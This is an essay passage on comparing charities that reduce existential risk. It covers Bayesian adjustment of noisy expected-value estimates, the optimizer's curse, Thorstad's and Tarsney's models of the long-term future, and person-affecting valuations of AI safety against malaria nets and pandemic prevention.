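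*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats their paradox as a reason to set formal decision theory aside when the values are huge. A donor who has already decided to fund work on existential risk often doesn't need to settle this question, because the value of the future cancels out in a comparison of two projects that might prevent the same catastrophe.

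A rule that rounds very small probabilities down to zero could change the ranking, but for a bad reason. Suppose a donor ignores any chance below 1 in a million. A $2 million grant that lowers the risk by 2 in a million would count, but four $500,000 grants that each lower it by 0.5 in a million would not, even though together they would do as much good.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Karnofsky mainly objected to bad estimates. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that donors should not rank charities by rough calculations, even when these are as likely to be too low as too high. If one restaurant has three reviews averaging five stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would rightly trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for this by adding the equivalent of ten reviews to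 every beer at the site's average score, then 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

A donor can make the same adjustment for charities by combining the estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate. If both have bell-shaped distributions, the best combination is an average that weights each by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). GiveWell got the derivation from Dario Amodei, who much later became the head of Anthropic.

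Take a scale that counts factors of ten, so that 0 is a typical project, 1 is ten times as good and 6 is a million times as good. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of projects between a tenth and ten times as good as the typical one. Somebody now estimates that a project is a million times as good, but the estimate has a standard error of 3, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The adjusted figure is

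(0 ÷ 1² + 6 ÷ 3²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 3²) = 0.6

Since 10^0.6 is about 4, the claimed factor of a million becomes about four.

Karnofsky had seen donors multiply a rough estimate by 10% or 1% to be cautious. Even the 1% discount would reduce the claimed factor of a million only to 10,000. The right adjustment depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. If a project looks only 100 times as good as a typical one, but with a standard error of 0.5, the adjusted estimate is about 40 times, so it should rank above the project with the claimed factor of a million.

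The table applies the formula to the same claim of a million under different assumptions.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Standard error of 1 | Standard error of 2 | Standard error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are medians. The average is higher on this kind of scale because a small chance of an enormous factor pulls it up. With a prior of 1 and an error of 3, the average is about 43, compared with 14 for a project that nobody has examined. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore rate the project about three times as highly after seeing the estimate.

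The gap between AI and pandemics shrinks in the same way. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is 5,500 times as cost-effective as pandemic prevention. If the same prior applies to both and each figure has a standard error of 3, AI's advantage falls to a factor of 2.4. AI stays ahead only because the errors are the same size. If the pandemic figure is more reliable, the two need different adjustments, and the order can change.

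Karnofsky thought this reasoning also solved the problem of the mugger. Suppose we now measure value in ordinary units, with a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a value of X with a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so promising more makes the mugger's offer less attractive.

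### Why the best-looking option is probably overrated

Choosing the highest of many estimates adds a further error, known as the optimizer's curse, even when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose that ten projects are equally good and that each estimate has a standard error of a factor of ten. The project with the highest estimate will typically seem about 30 times as good as it is. With 100 projects, that figure rises to about 300.

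The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to come out far above the rest. An AI project would probably top a list that mixes malaria nets, biosecurity and AI safety, even if AI projects were no better on average. Donors can't avoid the curse by refusing to calculate. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that an informal choice between funding opportunities also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best.

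### Which prior?

The choice of prior can matter more than the estimate. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took a published figure of roughly $100 per life saved by treating parasitic worms, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of charities. Two priors that both fit this figure give very different costs for an average charity. It should save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities cover a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they cover only a tenfold range.

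In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) argued that only an extreme prior could rule out work on existential risk. MIRI paid for the article. One of Karnofsky's illustrations combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, ten standard deviations away. That prior makes a value of 10 about 10^22 times less likely than 0. Someone who sees such an estimate should suspect that the prior was wrong.

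Kaas also quoted Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. A bell-curve prior in ordinary units would make this observed difference almost impossible. This is a much weaker objection to a prior that applies the bell curve to factors of ten. If the standard deviation is one factor of ten, a project 300 times as good as the typical one is only two and a half standard deviations above it.

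Kaas then tried a simpler model, in which an estimate is either right or worthless. Salamon had estimated that AI risk research saves about eight lives per dollar, while the best aid charities were thought to save a life for about $1,000. AI risk research would save more lives per dollar, even counting only people alive today, unless her estimate had less than roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But an estimate can be badly wrong without being worthless. Greaves and MacAskill later put the cost of reducing AI risk at up to 100,000 times Salamon's figure, and an error of that size would make aid more cost-effective.

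Another of Kaas's models uses a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve. In his example, one project in 1,000 is as good as the best international aid, and one in a million is 100 times better than that. He argued that good evidence can overcome such odds. A traveller who runs into a friend abroad recognises the friend at once, even though the odds against meeting that person may have been billions to one. This is true, but a familiar face is much stronger evidence than a chain of guesses about AI.

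Data from global health give some support to priors of this kind. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* finds that a power law fits published estimates, but warns that errors make extreme values look more common than they are. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* notes that shrinkage matters much less when the best projects are far better than the average one, because ordinary errors are then small compared with the real differences. That is a good reason not to shrink the estimate for a well-measured health programme very much. The argument is weaker for AI safety, where estimates multiply several guesses together and their errors can be as extreme as the differences between projects.

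Kaas also warned against making the adjustment twice. If whoever produced an estimate has already lowered it for seeming too good to be true, a donor with the same doubts should not lower it again. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure, for example, already has such caution built in.

In the discussion of Kaas's article, Karnofsky agreed with its title. He had meant to rule out charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own effectiveness. He and Kaas both thought an existential-risk charity needed a good argument for its likely impact, so they mainly disagreed about how good that argument had to be and whether MIRI had one.

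### Karnofsky's verdict on the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had judged that case in 2012, in a long assessment of the Singularity Institute. He declined to recommend the charity and gave three main objections to its theory:

1. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that an all-powerful AI was "Friendly", he thought switching it on would end badly more than 90% of the time. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
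2. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that pursues goals. He expected something more like Google Maps, a tool that suggests a route and leaves the user to decide.
3. The future might look so different that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. He put the chance of this at over 90%.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had published little research for its size, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over, generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the institute had failed to answer them clearly in writing.

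Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so the distinction between tools and agents is less reassuring than Karnofsky hoped. His doubts about the theory's relevance have held up better, since the tiling research has had no evident effect on how companies make AI safe.

His objections to the charity's argument did not lead him to dismiss the cause. He called reducing existential risk a relatively promising area for philanthropy, and later ran Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety.

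Karnofsky's most serious charge was that the institute might raise the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it did have would be harmful. Shrinking an estimate towards that of a typical project does not account for this possibility. The logarithmic scale cannot represent negative effects, as Ord noted in the discussion of Karnofsky's 2011 post.

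### Help or harm?

Philosophers call people's inability to foresee most of the consequences of their actions "cluelessness". Much of it is harmless because the good and bad possibilities cancel. For example, a donation might delay a stranger's journey home and so change which child the stranger has, but the new child is as likely to make the world better as worse. Cases are harder when there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Safety research may prevent a catastrophe, or it may make AI more useful and hasten it, as critics say of training on human feedback.

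Suppose that a project has a 55% chance of lowering existential risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value is

0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

or a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to help. If the harm would be 25% larger than the benefit, the project is slightly worse than doing nothing. A donor who can only say that the chance of helping is between 45% and 65% has a range from −10% to +30% of the apparent value.

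The chance that work does harm can change a ranking as easily as noise can. On the earlier like-for-like assumptions, removing 0.01 points of existential risk costs $100 million for AI and about $330 million for pandemics. If AI work has a 55% chance of helping and pandemic work an 80% chance, and each otherwise does as much harm as it would have done good, the costs become $1 billion and $550 million, which makes pandemic prevention the better buy. Those percentages are invented, and biosecurity can backfire too, for instance by teaching attackers about dangerous methods. But donors who spend weeks refining estimates of how much good the work does should spend at least some of that time on whether it does more good than harm.

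### Do charities really differ astronomically?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in 2014 that most charities differ much less in expected value than effective altruists claim. He thought many differ by a factor of 10 to 100 at most, and those in the same field usually by a factor of less than 5. He found it almost impossible to believe that work on the far future is 10^30 times as valuable as other charity, because everything people do now has some effect on the far future.

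In his main example, charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar at its central task and charity B does 1. Each also has three side effects, such as training staff or changing what donors care about. Adding them up gives

(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 147

so A is 147 times as good as B, not 1,000 times. A has larger side effects as well, but its lead there is much smaller than its lead at the central task.

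Tomasik gave several other reasons to expect smaller differences. An outstanding charity can often raise money from someone else, so a donation to it makes less difference. Ideas and people also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a seemingly useless cause later move to an important one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as valuable as recruiting for the important one. If a charity that sends homeopaths to poor countries takes 5% of its donations from people who would otherwise have given to a good health charity, each dollar it raises does about 5% as much harm as a dollar to the good charity does good.

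*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replies that direct and indirect effects may multiply instead of adding. It writes total impact as I = D × F, where D is the direct effect and F is the factor by which later consequences magnify it. If one charity has 1,000 times the direct effect of another and F is the same on average for both, its total effect is also 1,000 times as large. The calculation requires D and F to be uncorrelated, which the post does not establish.

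Each model fits some effects. The later effects of saving lives grow with the number of people saved, so they fit the multiplying model. The adding model is better for the skills that staff learn, which depend more on the charity's budget than on its success. Tomasik is probably right that a ratio of 10^30 is impossible once every charity gets credit for its effects on the far future, but ratios in the thousands or more are still possible. Kaas estimated that saving one life in a poor country might bring space settlement forward by less than a billionth of a year, which is worth far less than even a one-in-a-billion reduction in existential risk.

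We can also learn more from Tomasik's argument about the size of these effects than about their direction. He gives the example of a charity with an expected value of exactly zero. Further study would almost certainly move the estimate away from zero, but it could just as easily become negative as positive, so the donor has no reason to give to the charity now.

### What careful donors do instead

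Donors who accept these criticisms still have to decide where to give. Amodei, commenting on Karnofsky's 2011 post, thought that maximising expected value could be the right goal even though writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it.

One response is to use ranges instead of single numbers. If the like-for-like prices of $100 million for AI and $330 million for pandemics each have an independent standard error of a factor of ten, the probability that AI is cheaper is only about 64%. A donor who saw just the two prices might be much more confident that AI is cheaper.

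Another is to examine the choice from as many angles as possible, as GiveWell recommended in a second 2011 post for judging charities when the information is poor. If nine independent estimates, each with a standard error of 3, all put a project at a million times the typical value, the shrinkage formula gives an adjusted factor of 1,000, compared with 4 for a single estimate. But nine experts who have read the same articles do not provide nine independent estimates. Also, even with nine good studies of how likely an AI catastrophe is, the donor would still have to guess how much of that risk $1 billion removes.

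Splitting the money can make sense too, especially for a large funder. Suppose each doubling of spending on AI safety removes three times as much risk as a doubling of spending on pandemics. A funder who controlled all the money in both fields should give AI safety three quarters of it, because at that point the next dollar does the same amount of good in either field. A small donor can't change the proportions much, and should give everything to whichever field has less than its share under that split. Uncertainty alone is not a reason for a small donor to split a gift, but one who learns from making grants may want to try more than one field.

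Finally, donors can pay to learn more before they commit. Suppose an AI project is equally likely to reduce existential risk by ten in a million per $1 million or to have no effect, while a biosecurity project would certainly reduce it by four in a million. A donor with $10 million should choose the AI project, which would reduce the risk by 50 in a million on average. If a study could reveal whether the AI project works, the donor could fund it if it does and biosecurity if it doesn't, for an average reduction of seven in a million per $1 million left after paying for the study. The study would be worth buying for up to about $2.9 million.

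In 2012, Karnofsky suggested that donors who wanted to reduce existential risk but found no convincing charity could put their money in a fund reserved for the cause until better options appeared. This keeps the choice open, but if advanced AI arrives soon, the money may come too late. Studies may also come too late, and they may be unable to answer many of the most important questions in time, such as how much risk a research programme removes.

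## Does the ranking survive if the far future counts for less?

A donor can trust every estimate of how much risk a grant removes and still doubt that the future is worth billions of times as much as the present. Humanity may not last long, the effects of today's grants may fade within a few centuries, or people who don't exist yet may have no claim on anyone's money. Each of these doubts lowers V, the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

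### High risk makes for a short future

People who worry about existential risk often quote high figures for it, as if a bigger danger made the work more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that it usually doesn't. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth

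v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v ÷ r. The project therefore gains

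(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

When the risk is higher, the project can remove more of it, but the future it saves is shorter, and these two effects cancel exactly. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, tests ways to escape this result. One is to let centuries become more valuable over time. Their value might grow with the cube of the time elapsed if humanity spread through space in every direction. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then gain about 60 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million if it is 0.2%. So growth makes the stakes astronomical only for someone who is already optimistic about survival. Another way is to suppose that a project cuts the risk by 10% in every century forever. With constant value and a risk of 20%, that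 gains five ninths of a century's worth.

Still, gaining a fraction of a century can be worth the money. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life. If r is 20%, lowering this century's risk by one in a million gains five millionths of a century, or 4 million years of life. If that reduction cost $10 million, an invented figure, each year of life would cost $2.50. A malaria net grant that averts a child's death for $4,100 costs about $68 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. Under Thorstad's model, existential-risk work loses its astronomical lead over nets, but it stays somewhat ahead if the invented figure is anywhere near right.

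### The time of perils

The astronomical stakes return if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000 centuries, and the same cut gains

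(f × 0.2) × 10,000v = 2,000 × f × v

The multiplier depends on how soon the perilous period ends and how far the risk then falls. The table shows the gain in multiples of f × v, calculated with Thorstad's formula and a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
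| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 28 | 270 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thorstad explains the bottom row with a comparison. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but who would have a long and happy life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did this weekend, so they should enjoy the time instead.

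### Why would the danger pass?

People who expect the risk to fall usually cite advanced AI. A superintelligent system, or a world government that relied on one, might watch for dangerous technology everywhere and stop anyone from using it. AI would then be both the largest danger of the period and the reason it ends. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. This is a big gap because many of the pessimists he is answering believe superintelligence will arrive this century.

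He does examine three other arguments. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would cut risk by a factor of thousands. For example, he considers uniting the world's nations. A country with 5% of the world's population has a twentieth as many citizens to protect as a world government would, so he reckons that uniting with the rest could make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to those in charge. For India and China, which each have over 15%, the factor is below seven.

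The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a society that spends optimally puts more and more into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's welfare and they have more to lose. In his model, this drives the risk towards zero under some conditions. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists think the danger comes from new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and later generations.

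The last argument is that settling space would protect humanity from any single disaster. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and volcanoes, which account for very little of the risk by Ord's estimates. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years away are thousands of years off.

Critics reply that a constant risk is also a strong assumption. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century would leave humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years, however many star systems it had settled. They find it more natural to expect the risk to fall as civilisation spreads out, because one disaster would no longer reach everyone. Humanity's long survival also shows that the risk was low for most of its history, so a rise followed by a fall is not obviously stranger than a permanent rise.

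In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he claims only that it lacks good support, which is easier to defend. A donor doesn't need to be sure whether the hypothesis is true. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it never falls, the average gain is still about 200 × f × v.

### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

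In a separate paper, Thorstad lists three mistakes that he thinks inflate the usual calculations. One is treating a cut in the total risk over all time as if it were as easy as a cut in one century's risk. In a cautious estimate, Bostrom equated a risk reduction of 10^-8 with saving a hundred million lives, assuming that humanity would otherwise have a billion years, or ten million centuries, on Earth. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century. Crediting a project with the whole period therefore means assuming that the project or something else will make all those centuries safe.

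The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the project does not address. The third is to assume that the future will hold as many people as its resources could support. *High risk, low reward* points out that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

All three corrections reduce V. They reduce it by about the same factor for two projects that both act this century and prevent human extinction, so AI safety still ranks the same relative to pandemic prevention.

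### When influence fades

The effects of a grant may not last, even if civilisation does. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) models this with "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters what the donor achieved. If a grant saves humanity from extinction, a later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. If the grant fails, another intelligent species might evolve and take humanity's place. The model assumes these events arrive at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that the grant still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

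Tarsney compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million in cash for very poor people, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life. He counts only the benefits that begin a thousand years from now, and chooses most of his figures to understate the value of the risk project. He assumes that if everybody on Earth worked on survival for those thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

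His result depends on whether humanity leaves the solar system:

- If it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star, the risk project wins when r is below about 1.8 in 10,000 a year. That is one nullifying event every 5,500 years on average.
- If 6 billion people stay on Earth, the risk project wins only when r is below 4 in 100 million, or one event every 25 million years.

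The published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, replaces cash with vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about $3,000 according to GiveWell's 2021 figures. This raises the benchmark to 10,000 years of healthy life but lowers the first threshold only to 1.35 in 10,000.

The assumed effect of the grant matters more. At the forum user's price, $1 million buys a reduction of one in a million, 50 million times Tarsney's figure. If that gain lasts the thousand years, and r is then as high as 1% a year, the grant produces 600,000 years of healthy life, or 60 times the vitamin A benchmark, even though nobody ever leaves the Earth.

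Tarsney also finds that uncertainty raises the expected value of the risk project. Nearly all of that value can come from small chances that humanity spreads through space, becomes very stable and runs vast numbers of minds on computers. A donor who refuses to act on such small chances will value the project less.

Tarsney's model affects the ranking of projects whose results last for different lengths of time. Extinction is about as permanent as anything can be, while a law or a social norm can disappear within decades. In the space-settlement case, cutting r, the yearly chance that a result is overturned, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes a grant 10,000 times as valuable. So an improvement in values or institutions that is ten times as likely to be overturned each year could be worth one ten-thousandth as much as an equally likely rescue from extinction. Tarsney therefore recommends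 working towards very stable states of the world whose opposites are also very stable.

### If only people alive today count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so nobody loses anything by never being born. In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom wrote that, on such a view, if nobody alive at the time would live to see space settled, extinction would mean that each of the six billion people then living lost about 40 years of life. He put this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would no longer outrank everything else.

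He then reversed part of this conclusion. New medicine might stop ageing within the lifetime of people alive today, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Those people could then have perhaps billions of years of experience to lose. To have those years, they would have to survive themselves, as well as humanity surviving. Some of them die with each year of delay, so speed regains some weight against safety.

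Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence puts numbers on this. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

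which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually short. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about eight months for a starting risk of 20%, nine years for 50%, and zero for 10%. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least roughly two percentage points, because about 2.5% of people die during that year.

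That is a far higher bar than the one for a donor who counts future generations, and it affects some AI options more than others. In the earlier example, an extra year of safety research removed about 0.16 points of risk. If that is typical, advocating a year's delay does harm on this view, while research that makes AI safer without delaying it remains just as valuable. Bostrom favours developing AI quickly but pausing briefly once a system capable of superintelligence exists, since researchers could then test the actual system and learn quickly.

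In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Replying to critics on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a better view. The short delays in the paper also depend on assuming 1,400-year lifespans, so a donor who counts only living people but expects ordinary lifespans has much less reason to hurry.

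### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They object that the argument from a vast future would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for things like road safety, avoids this problem.

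Their 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century comes to 1.85% over a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is about 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. At the usual American value of around $10 million per life, each citizen should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the risk. That totals $34 trillion for 340 million people, so removing even a hundredth of the risk would be worth $340 billion to Americans alone.

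Shulman and Thornley conclude that many available measures pass this test, and that governments following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments devoted to the far future. Refuges built to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, for example, do little for present people, but they think governments should fund these as an extra if voters are willing to pay.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar result for AI alone. The same $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk is more than a year of American output per person. Spread over two decades, it gives the 5% of GDP a year mentioned earlier. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified without placing any value on future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion, over 150 times what donors worldwide were expected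 to give to AI safety in 2026. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

These calculations show what a government should do, but a donor needs a stricter test. Saving American lives for $5 million each is a bargain for the US government, but a donor could save over a thousand children with the same $5 million.

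### The price of a present life

Suppose a project costs $10 million and lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's Congo nets avert deaths at about $4,100 each, so the project is more than three times as cost-effective. A child saved by a net may have 60 years to live, against an average of 40 for the victims of a global catastrophe. Counting years instead of lives cuts the lead to about two.

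The two are equally good when a one-in-a-million reduction costs about $33 million. The table converts prices from earlier in the same way.

| Source of the price | Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Forum user's limit | $1 million | $125 |
| Median of collected limits | $4.6 million | $575 |
| Example above | $10 million | $1,250 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | $100 million | $12,500 |
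| Greaves and MacAskill, asteroid search up to 2012 | $200 billion | $25 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, pandemics | $550 billion | $69 million |

AI safety research can therefore be more or less cost-effective than nets, depending on whose guess the donor believes. As before, the first two rows show only what people said they would pay. At the last two prices, the research fails even the American government's test of $10 million per life, at least if preventing extinction is all it achieves.

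### Which options gain and lose

Counting only present lives shrinks V and also changes which disasters are worst, because a war that kills most of humanity is then nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. The next table uses Ord's probabilities for the coming century and assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5.5 billion people and that $1 billion removes 1% of any danger.

| Danger | Price per 0.01 points of existential risk | Expected deaths | Cost per life saved |
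|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 million | 800 million | $125 |
| Engineered pandemics | $330 million | 240 million | $420 |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 275 million | $360 |

AI safety still ranks first, but preventing nuclear war goes from costing a hundred times as much for the same benefit to about three times as much, roughly level with preventing pandemics. AI safety's lead would be smaller if an AI takeover left many people alive, and the pandemic figure leaves out outbreaks that kill millions without ending civilisation. But many of the nuclear and pandemic deaths would come late in the century, among people not yet born. A donor with a strict person-affecting view wouldn't count those deaths, which favours AI safety if advanced AI arrives in the next decade or two.

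Projects that improve the future without making humanity more likely to reach it lose far more of their value. Rules for dividing up distant galaxies and work on behalf of computer minds that may not exist for centuries do almost nothing for people alive today. But preventing an AI-enabled dictatorship keeps much of its value, because people alive today would have to live under one.

Slow, broad interventions lose for a similar reason. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, only about 29% of today's population will be alive in 50 years, when better schooling or a campaign against iodine deficiency might produce its first great scientists. The time of perils weakens the case for such work even for a donor who values every future generation, because a reform that takes 50 years to improve humanity's judgement will probably come too late if the danger peaks when AI arrives. Delay matters much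 less for recruiting safety researchers, since a six-year wait lowers its value by only about 14% at the same death rate. Faster medical research could even gain, because living people would be its main beneficiaries.
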